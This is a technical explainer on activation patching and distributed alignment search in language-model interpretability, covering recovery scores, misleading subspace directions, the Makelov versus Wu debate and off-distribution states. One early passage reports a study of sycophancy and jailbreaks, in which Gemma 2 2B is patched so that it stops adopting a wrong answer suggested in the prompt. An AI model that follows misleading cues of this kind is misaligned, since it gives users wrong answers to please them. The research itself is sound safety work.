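Recovery can exceed 1 without a fault in the experiment. Zhang and Nanda, for example, report 1.04 for the S-inhibition heads. A recovery above 1 is impossible only when the patch replaces everything that differs between the runs.

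Marín describes a conflict between the patching code and a widely used software library, in which each repeatedly triggered the other. The program sometimes crashed and sometimes returned invalid numbers without an error message.

### Patching every layer at once

If single patches fail, a researcher can patch everything to see how much recovery is possible. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, before training models to give the same answer with and without misleading cues. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and copied in activations from the same questions without the suggestion. They added padding tokens at the start of the shorter prompt to make the lengths equal.

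| Patch | Share of answers that avoided the suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 | 65% |
| All layers, all prompt positions | 86% |

The single-layer patch gained 16 percentage points, 43% of the 37 points gained by patching all layers. Irpan and colleagues explain that more thorough patching leaves fewer paths by which the suggestion can affect the answer.

The 21-point gap between patching layer 20 and patching all layers may come from how the reply unfolds, rather than from the suggestion taking effect across many layers. If the layer-20 patch also covered every prompt position, it replaced everything that later layers read when predicting the first token of the reply. That prediction should have been the same as with all layers patched, so the gap would have to arise after the first token.

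Each new reply token attends to the prompt again at every layer. After the layer-20 patch, the states in earlier layers still contain the suggestion, so it can still reach the reply tokens. The all-layer patch removes most of these states. Irpan and colleagues mention this route as a possible cause of the remaining 14%, along with ordinary factual errors. One could test this explanation by making the model answer with a letter as its first token. If the explanation is right, the two patches should then give the same result.

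The 86% result shows that replacing the prompt's states can prevent most of the failure, but not where the failure occurs. An experiment with a flat single-layer map needs a result like this, because otherwise the flat map could be due to a faulty patch. Layer 20 was the only single layer in the comparison, so another might have done better.

### Zero recovery on hard tasks

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a flat result to argue that some tasks have no localized mechanism. Nadaf studied function vectors, making each one by averaging the final-token state over prompts that contain worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task when the prompt has no examples.

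Nadaf tested 12 tasks in six models, with eight wordings of each task, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf then patched the residual stream, one layer at a time, between a run that used a function vector made from the same wording as the prompt and a run that used one made from a different wording. At the best layer, past tenses, plurals, first letters and antonyms reached 100% in several models. Reversing the letters of a word or the sentiment of a phrase stayed at zero in every model tested.

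Nadaf concludes that transfer between wordings is concentrated at specific layers for easy tasks and that hard tasks "have no localized computation to recover". The following results cast doubt on the second claim.

| Task and model | Correct with the vector from the same wording | Correct after patching the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense, Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 100% |
| English to Spanish, Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 0% |
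| Capitals, Gemma-2-9B instruct | 98% | 0% |
| Reversing a word, Gemma-2-9B instruct | 39% | 0% |
| Reversing sentiment, Gemma-2-9B instruct | 20% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the vector usually failed even with its own wording, so there were few correct answers to copy. For capitals, the vector worked very well, but patching still gave zero. A last-layer patch should at least have reproduced the first token of the source run's answer. The zero may therefore come from the implementation, the scoring or an unlucky choice of wordings, since Nadaf sampled at most five pairs of wordings per task.

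The perfect scores are also ambiguous, because they measure the share of correct answers after the patch without subtracting the share that was correct before it. For plurals in Llama-3.1-8B, vectors from other wordings did slightly better than vectors from the same wording (89% compared with 85%). On average, using a different wording caused no loss for the patch to repair, so a high score doesn't show where a loss occurred.

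The design also cannot show whether a mechanism is absent or redundant, because it patches only one layer at a time. If the answer returned only when two routes were restored together, the map of patching effects could be just as flat.

### Testing a flat result

The first step is to test the patch on a case with a known answer. If both prompts end in the same token and the model uses rotary position encodings, copying the outputs of *all* heads at the final token from the success run must give a recovery of 1, even when the prompts differ in length. The final token starts with the same embedding in both runs, and with the head outputs copied, each MLP layer also receives the same input as in the success run. Any other recovery points to a fault in the patch.

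A second control is to run the same code on a task where the site that restores the answer is already known. On the names task, for instance, patching the replaced name in the early layers should restore the answer. This also checks that the code reads and writes activations at the right positions.

If the controls succeed and single patches have little effect in either direction, the next step is to patch several heads together. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which make 523,776 pairs, so patching random halves of the heads takes much less compute than testing every pair. In the idealized cases below, each patch copies 512 randomly chosen heads at the final token, and no other component compensates.

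| Mechanism | Result of patching random halves |
|---|---|
| Two heads, both needed | Full recovery in about 25% of draws, otherwise none |
| Any two of three heads needed | Full recovery in 50% of draws, otherwise none |
| All heads contribute equally | Recovery of about 0.5 in every draw |

The last two rows both average 0.5, so the researcher has to look at the individual draws. The score should be logit difference, because probability can make a gradual effect look sudden.

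If some draws succeed and others fail, a search by halving can find the heads responsible:

1. Put all 1,024 heads in a random order.
2. Patch the first 512. If the answer returns, try the first 256, and if not, try the first 768.
3. Keep halving the remaining range. After ten patches, one head is left, and adding it to those before it restores the answer.
4. Repeat with new random orders.

The search will keep ending at one of the same two heads if both are needed, but usually at a different head each time if the mechanism is distributed. The search relies on added heads never undoing the recovery. Heads that make the correct answer less likely can undo it, so the resulting set is worth testing directly.

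That test needs a comparison with random sets of the same number of heads, because patching many heads may change the answer no matter which ones are patched. Gupta and colleagues included this control in their work on misleading cues.

Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend the opposite test, noising everything outside the chosen set and checking that the model still answers correctly. They advise using varied prompts so that every part of the proposed mechanism has to work. But a set that passes can still be incomplete. As *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* points out, reproducing the behaviour requires only one input to each OR circuit, so the set may omit a backup that would matter if the original were disabled.

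## Changing an answer through a direction the model does not normally use

Patching a whole head or layer copies everything in its output. If the two prompts are worded differently, this includes information about position and phrasing that the researcher may not want to transfer. Subspace patching copies only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. But a researcher who searches for the direction that best restores the answer may find one that the model never uses for the task.

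### Copying one direction

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The dot product v · h measures how far an activation h extends along it. To patch along v, the researcher replaces that one number in the destination run with its value from the source run:

patched = destination + (v · source - v · destination) v

If v is (1, 0, 0), this copies the first entry and leaves the other two unchanged. Most directions mix many entries. Patching several perpendicular directions at once requires one such term for each.

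An activation can have thousands of entries, so nobody can try every direction. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one instead:

1. Choose pairs of prompts, and decide what the model should answer after a successful patch.
2. Patch along a random direction and read the output.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the direction so that the wanted answer becomes more likely, keeping the model's weights fixed.
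4. Repeat over many pairs, then test the direction on new ones.

The training usually minimizes this quantity:

loss = - average of ln P(wanted answer after the patch)

The usual test score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs that give the wanted answer. In the Canberra case, any direction that makes the model answer Canberra on the failure prompt would lower the loss, regardless of how the patch produces that answer.

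### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the search can go wrong. A patch along v works only if the two runs differ along v and the rest of the model responds to changes along v. A direction can get these two properties from separate sources. Suppose that d and m are perpendicular directions of length 1:

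- d is *disconnected*: the two runs differ along it, but the rest of the model ignores it.
- m is *dormant*: it has the same value in both runs, but the output would change if that value changed.

Now let v = (d + m) / √2, and let Δ be the difference between the two runs along d. Since the runs don't differ along m:

v · source - v · destination = Δ / √2

change made by the patch = (Δ / √2) v = (Δ / 2) d + (Δ / 2) m

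Only the change along m affects the model's output. Patching along d alone would have no effect because the model does not use d, and patching along m alone would have none because the two activations do not differ along m. If v makes an angle α with d, the change along m is Δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees, when v contains equal shares of d and m.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that returns its input:

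hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the input to the output. Suppose the destination input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the patch copies | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂, both in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
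| Direction (1, 1, 0) / √2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fifth row, the two runs differ by 4/√2 along the direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But h₃ still contains 1, and the extra 4 comes from h₂, which is zero for every real input. The patched state (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution because natural states have the form (x, 0, x). Copying h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect on the output, but someone who saw only the output of this patch might conclude that the network stores its input in those two units.

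The state (1, 0, 5) in the first row doesn't have the natural form either, even though that patch goes through the unit the network uses. So an off-distribution state doesn't by itself show that a patch is in the wrong place.

### An MLP layer that seemed to carry a name's position

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in GPT-2 small on the names task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 mainly pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name mover heads use this position to avoid the repeated name. The layer 8 MLP sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

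The test pairs differed only in the order of the names: "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer to both is "Mary". If a patch changes only the information about position, the name movers should avoid "Mary" instead of "John", so a successful patch should make the model give the wrong answer, "John".

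Recovery is no use here, because the logit difference is about the same for both prompts and the formula would divide by almost zero. Makelov and colleagues used the fractional logit difference decrease instead:

decrease = 1 - (patched logit difference / original logit difference)

The measure is 0% if nothing changes, 100% if the two names have equal logits, and above 100% if the model prefers "John". Each direction was trained on several hundred pairs and tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training.

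| What the patch copies at the final token | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | -8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

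Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary", yet patching a single direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and its output matrix maps them to an update with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation cannot affect the layer's output. The part of the trained direction in these ignored dimensions had a length of 0.65 and the rest had a length of 0.75, close to the equal split that the construction predicts. Removing the ignored part from the direction eliminated most of the patch's effect, even though patching that part alone has no effect.

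By contrast, the effect of the residual-stream direction barely changed when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three name movers can't read. They used the name movers for this test because every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component. As further evidence for this direction, they calculated, without training on the output, which direction most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity to the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. They also found that, on ordinary prompts, the S-inhibition heads were the only components whose contribution along the trained direction depended on the order of the names.

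The difference makes sense because a patch in the residual stream overwrites the earlier signal, while a patch inside the MLP layer leaves that signal in the residual stream and adds a second one. Similarly, h₃ keeps its 1 in the small network.

Training a larger subspace didn't solve the problem. Patching 100 directions in the MLP activation produced a 62% decrease, but the decrease was 17% when Makelov and colleagues split each direction into its ignored and effective parts and patched the two parts separately.

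In their most convincing control, they trained a direction in an MLP layer with random weights, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that layer's output to the real output of layer 8. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the direction in the real layer did. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on the layer's position in the network.

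Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Each of these layers receives the information, so its hidden neurons will differ between the prompts, and its output matrix can write almost any vector, including the one that the later component reads. If this expectation is right, trained directions could produce both kinds of misleading map: a researcher who tested one such layer might report a false localization, and one who tested them all might see a loss spread over many layers that play no part in it.

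### Why a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored

The same construction bears on the editing half of Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall. Their method, ROME, changes a fact by adding a simple term to the output matrix W of one MLP layer:

new W = W + a bᵀ

For a hidden activation u at a given token, the edit adds (b · u) a to the layer's output. A patch along v adds (v · source - v · u) W v. If a researcher sets a to the amount the patch adds and chooses b so that b · u = 1, the edit and the patch change the layer's output at that token by exactly the same amount.

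Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts. They trained a separate direction for each pair, for example to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches often worked, but they had almost no effect without their disconnected part. Copying the whole MLP activation also had almost no effect. Replacing each patch with the matching edit barely changed the output.

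The relationship also holds approximately in the other direction. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated ROME's edits by removing a single component from the hidden activation. When they took away the disconnected part of that component, the success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact.

This would explain an earlier finding by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) that ROME works even in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored. An edit can legitimately activate a dormant route, since the purpose of editing is to change the model, but its success does not show that the model had stored the original fact in the edited layer.

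### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject both the "illusion" label and the test behind it. Several of them developed distributed alignment search. They argue that activations naturally vary in many directions, and they see no reason why this variation would avoid dimensions that don't affect the next matrix's output. A good direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and removing that part can weaken the patch.

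They show this with the three-unit network, using h₃, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful to the computation. The output weights ignore any state along (0, -1, 2), because 2 × (-1) + 1 × 2 = 0. So the h₃ direction splits into an ignored part and an effective part:

(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

Patching from input 5 into input 1 along only the effective part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, h₃ would also be an illusion.

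The figure of 1.8, however, depends on the effective part having a length of only 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger, but rescaling removes the drop. The rescaled vector gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5.

Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the suspicious direction then passes too. Its effective part points the same way as that of h₃, so after rescaling it also gives 5. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. Neither version of the test can separate the two in this network. The test has more dimensions to use in GPT-2 small, where 768 remain after removing the ignored ones, but Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part doesn't prove that a direction is spurious.

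Patching along (1, 1, 0) / √2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, -1, 0) / √2 lowers it by 4, so the network could also be described as computing x - x + x, with h₁ and h₂ containing two copies of the input that cancel. Wu and colleagues see this as a legitimate second description of the same computation. Makelov and colleagues accept that it is mathematically possible, and show that rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the faithful and suspicious directions. But they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer on the route would contain strong signals that cancel almost perfectly. The random-weights result supports their view, since that layer was untrained and could not have learned a signal about names.

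Wu and colleagues also question whether there is much of an effect to explain. The patch in layer 8 flipped only 4.2% of answers, whereas they had reached about 85% in earlier work on another model. They interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that the fractional decrease in logit difference can be large even when the model's behaviour hardly changes. For example, if two names share all the probability and the right name's share falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, a 50% decrease.

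That example is correct but differs greatly from the actual experiment. The average logit difference on the test prompts was about 3.3, and a decrease of 46.7% would leave about 1.8. If there were only two possible answers, the probability of the right name would fall from 96% to 85%, which is a real change even though the answer stays the same.

Counting flipped answers has the opposite problem. It makes any component look irrelevant if several others can outweigh it. Wu and colleagues' own experiments show this. When they trained a direction separately in each attention head of layer 8, no head flipped any answers, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Together, those two flipped fewer than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the heads. But if 4.2% rules out the MLP layer, then 0% should also rule out heads that the model does use. Four heads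 write the position signal, so Makelov and colleagues have good reason to regard a change of nearly half from one component as substantial.

The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training only had to find a direction that makes the model output "Rome", and that direction may not work for any other landmark. Wu and colleagues are not surprised that such directions exist, and they argue that any search of this kind needs separate training and test examples.

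The names experiment used separate test examples. Makelov and colleagues also tested for overfitting by training on a single template with only two names. The resulting directions worked noticeably better on the training prompts than on new ones. Even so, training produced no strong direction in most layers far from the known mechanism.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda don't appear to have published a separate response to the reply. The closest is the conference version of their paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which adds Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, as an author. It keeps the word "illusion" and the same measurements for the names task, but describes the effect as strongest when the training overfits a small dataset.

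The two sides disagree more about wording than about where GPT-2 small handles the position of a name. Wu and colleagues also trained directions in the residual stream and the MLP layers, and concluded that the position information emerges in the attention block of layer 8 and that the MLP layers contain hardly any of it. Neither side thinks that a researcher should name the layer 8 MLP as the location.

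### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Copying the whole MLP activation gave -8%, while one direction inside it gave 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* offers a general explanation for such gaps. If one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole:

effect of whole ≈ effect of chosen part + effect of the rest

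The other directions in the MLP activation would therefore have to contribute about -55 percentage points. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions counteract it, and training that always rewards a larger effect favors such a direction.

The paper demonstrates this in the last layer's state at the final token, where copying the whole state always gives a recovery of exactly 1. One trained direction gave a recovery of about 3 on a set of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and recovery ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. Training the direction instead to match the effect of copying the whole state, with a penalty for any deviation, brought recovery close to 1, and this held across fourteen models.

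At most sites inside the network, directions trained in the usual way had larger effects than patching the whole state, including at some sites where whole-state patching had no significant effect. A map made from trained directions can therefore show strong effects where an ordinary patching map shows none.

Even patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% compared with 123.6%). A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that a direction is useless. But the extra 17 points aren't evidence that the direction is a purer version of the signal, since the training would favour a larger effect anyway.

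### Harmless and harmful off-distribution states

Copying part of an activation from one natural prompt to another can produce an off-distribution state, just as random noise can. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple proof for a case where the natural states fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) produces (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids this problem for every swap.

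Grant and colleagues examined how common the problem is by comparing natural and patched activations for three methods, including a form of distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

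Whether using such a direction matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the next matrix maps the change to zero, the change can't affect that matrix's output. A change can also be harmless if it alters only the size of a value and later layers use only its sign. Grant and colleagues call a change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or route that is inactive for natural inputs of that kind, or if it makes the model behave differently in some other context.

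One example of a hidden pathway is a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero if its input is negative. The network chooses class A if the total of the outputs is above zero. The patch adds the average difference between the A states and the B states.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
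| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the class from B to A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. The first patch therefore shows nothing about how the network normally recognizes A.

Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the first patch, the network still chooses A when that number is below 0.75, but it switches to C above that. On the natural states, the number would have to exceed 1.25 for the network to choose C. A patch that corrects the answer to the Canberra question in one wording could likewise cause a new error in another, and a researcher who tested only the first wording wouldn't notice.

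As one safeguard, they suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and checking whether the effect remains. In the example, the effect disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible. But the second patched state moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it worked through unit 1, which the network uses for A. That point is halfway between the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A. This safeguard can therefore reject a patch that used a normal route.

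Their other proposal is to add a penalty during training that keeps the patched activation close to natural ones:

penalty = ½ |patched - target|² - ½ cosine similarity(patched, target)

The penalty's target is the average of natural activations that have the properties the patched activation should have. Grant and colleagues tested the penalty on artificial data with ten classes, applying it only to the directions that mattered and using it in place of the usual loss.

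| Training | Earth mover's distance | Accuracy on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the wanted output | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Penalizing distance from the target | 0.007 | 99.9% |

The two directions would look equally good on accuracy alone. But when Grant and colleagues trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing, the penalty gave better results. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of the penalty to the usual loss also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy.

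Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target is also an average, and their own network shows that an average of natural states need not behave like any of them. In the Canberra case, the target should come from prompts that contain an opinion and still lead to the right answer. If the model nearly always follows the opinion, there may be very few such prompts.

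*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) turns the same idea into an automatic check for reward models, which score the answers of other models during training. The check measures how far a patched activation lies from natural ones, giving more weight to differences in directions where natural activations rarely vary. It labels a distant activation harmless if the patch has little effect and pernicious if the effect is large.

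This check is useful as a warning, but its label doesn't prove that a patch is misleading. In the three-unit network that returns its input, the patches to (3, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 5) both change the output by 4. Both states lie off the line of natural states, so the check would flag the faithful patch along with the suspicious one.

### Alignment maps that can do the task themselves

Distributed alignment search assumes that the information lies along straight directions. More general versions first transform the activation with a trained map, copy some of the transformed entries, and then reverse the map:

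patched = A⁻¹(transformed destination with the chosen entries replaced by the source's)

If A is a rotation, this is ordinary subspace patching. If A can also bend and stretch the space, it can find information stored in more complicated ways, but the map itself may perform the computation attributed to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can match any algorithm to a network. If so, a perfect score would not show that the network uses the algorithm.

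Suppose an activation encodes "Australia" but the model has not yet retrieved the capital. A flexible enough map could learn to retrieve the capital itself and put "Canberra" in one of the transformed entries. Patching that entry might then change the answer as planned, and the researcher would conclude that the model retrieves the capital several layers earlier than it does.

Straight directions are less flexible, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes reach higher accuracy than the network itself, and suggested that these maps may also learn the task.

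### More differences for the training to use

Prompts that differ in many ways probably make all of this worse. This is an inference from the construction of Makelov and colleagues and not something they tested, since their test prompts differed only in the order of two names. In that construction, the push along the dormant direction is half of the difference along the disconnected one:

push along the dormant direction = Δ / 2

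Suppose each unit of push raises the logit difference between Canberra and Sydney by 1, and the difference must rise by more than 4 to correct the answer. If the prompts differ by one word and Δ is 2, the push is 1 and the patch fails. If one prompt has an added opinion and a different length and tone, Δ might be 10, so the push is 5 and the answer changes to Canberra. The dormant direction is the same in both cases, and the rewording only increases the difference that training can use.

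A difference between the prompts is useful in this way only if it is consistent. If every failure prompt begins with "I think it is" and no success prompt does, nearly every activation after those words may contain a reliable trace of them. Training can then combine that trace with any dormant direction that helps change the answer. Varying the wording of the opinions and including success prompts that contain an opinion would each make this harder.

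The effect of a constant push also depends on the right answers. If the right answer is always "Yes", a constant push towards "Yes" will repair every failure. If it is "Yes" in half of the pairs and "No" in the rest, the same push helps one half and harms the other. If the answers are many different capitals, a single direction can't favour each correct city, but it could still make later heads attend less to the opinion. That would be a useful repair, but it wouldn't show that the failure began in the patched layer.

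One could test the inference by training a direction in an MLP layer with random weights. If that direction repairs more failures when the prompts differ in wording than when they differ by one word, the extra variation is responsible.

For a direction that seems to repair a failure caused by wording, the following checks are worth making:

1. Copy the whole activation at the same place. If this leaves the answer at Sydney but the trained direction restores Canberra, the direction needs other evidence before it counts as a location.
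2. Remove the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores, rescale the rest to length 1 and patch again. A large drop is a reason for suspicion, though not proof.
3. Patch between two prompts that are worded differently but both lead to Canberra. If the logit difference changes a lot, the direction is responding to the wording.
4. Repeat the training with random weights in the layer. If the result is just as good, the original result says little about that layer.
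5. Test on countries, opinions and phrasings that were not in the training set, and report both the logit difference and the share of corrected answers.
6. Compare the direction with one found without training on the output, such as the average difference between activations on success and failure prompts.
7. Find out which components write to the direction on ordinary prompts, and which later ones read it.
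8. Measure how far the patched activations are from natural ones, using natural prompts with the same wording as the destination.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP layer. This worked well on the names task, where the position signal had already reached the final token. It is a weaker safeguard in the Canberra case, because later heads can still read "Sydney" at other tokens.
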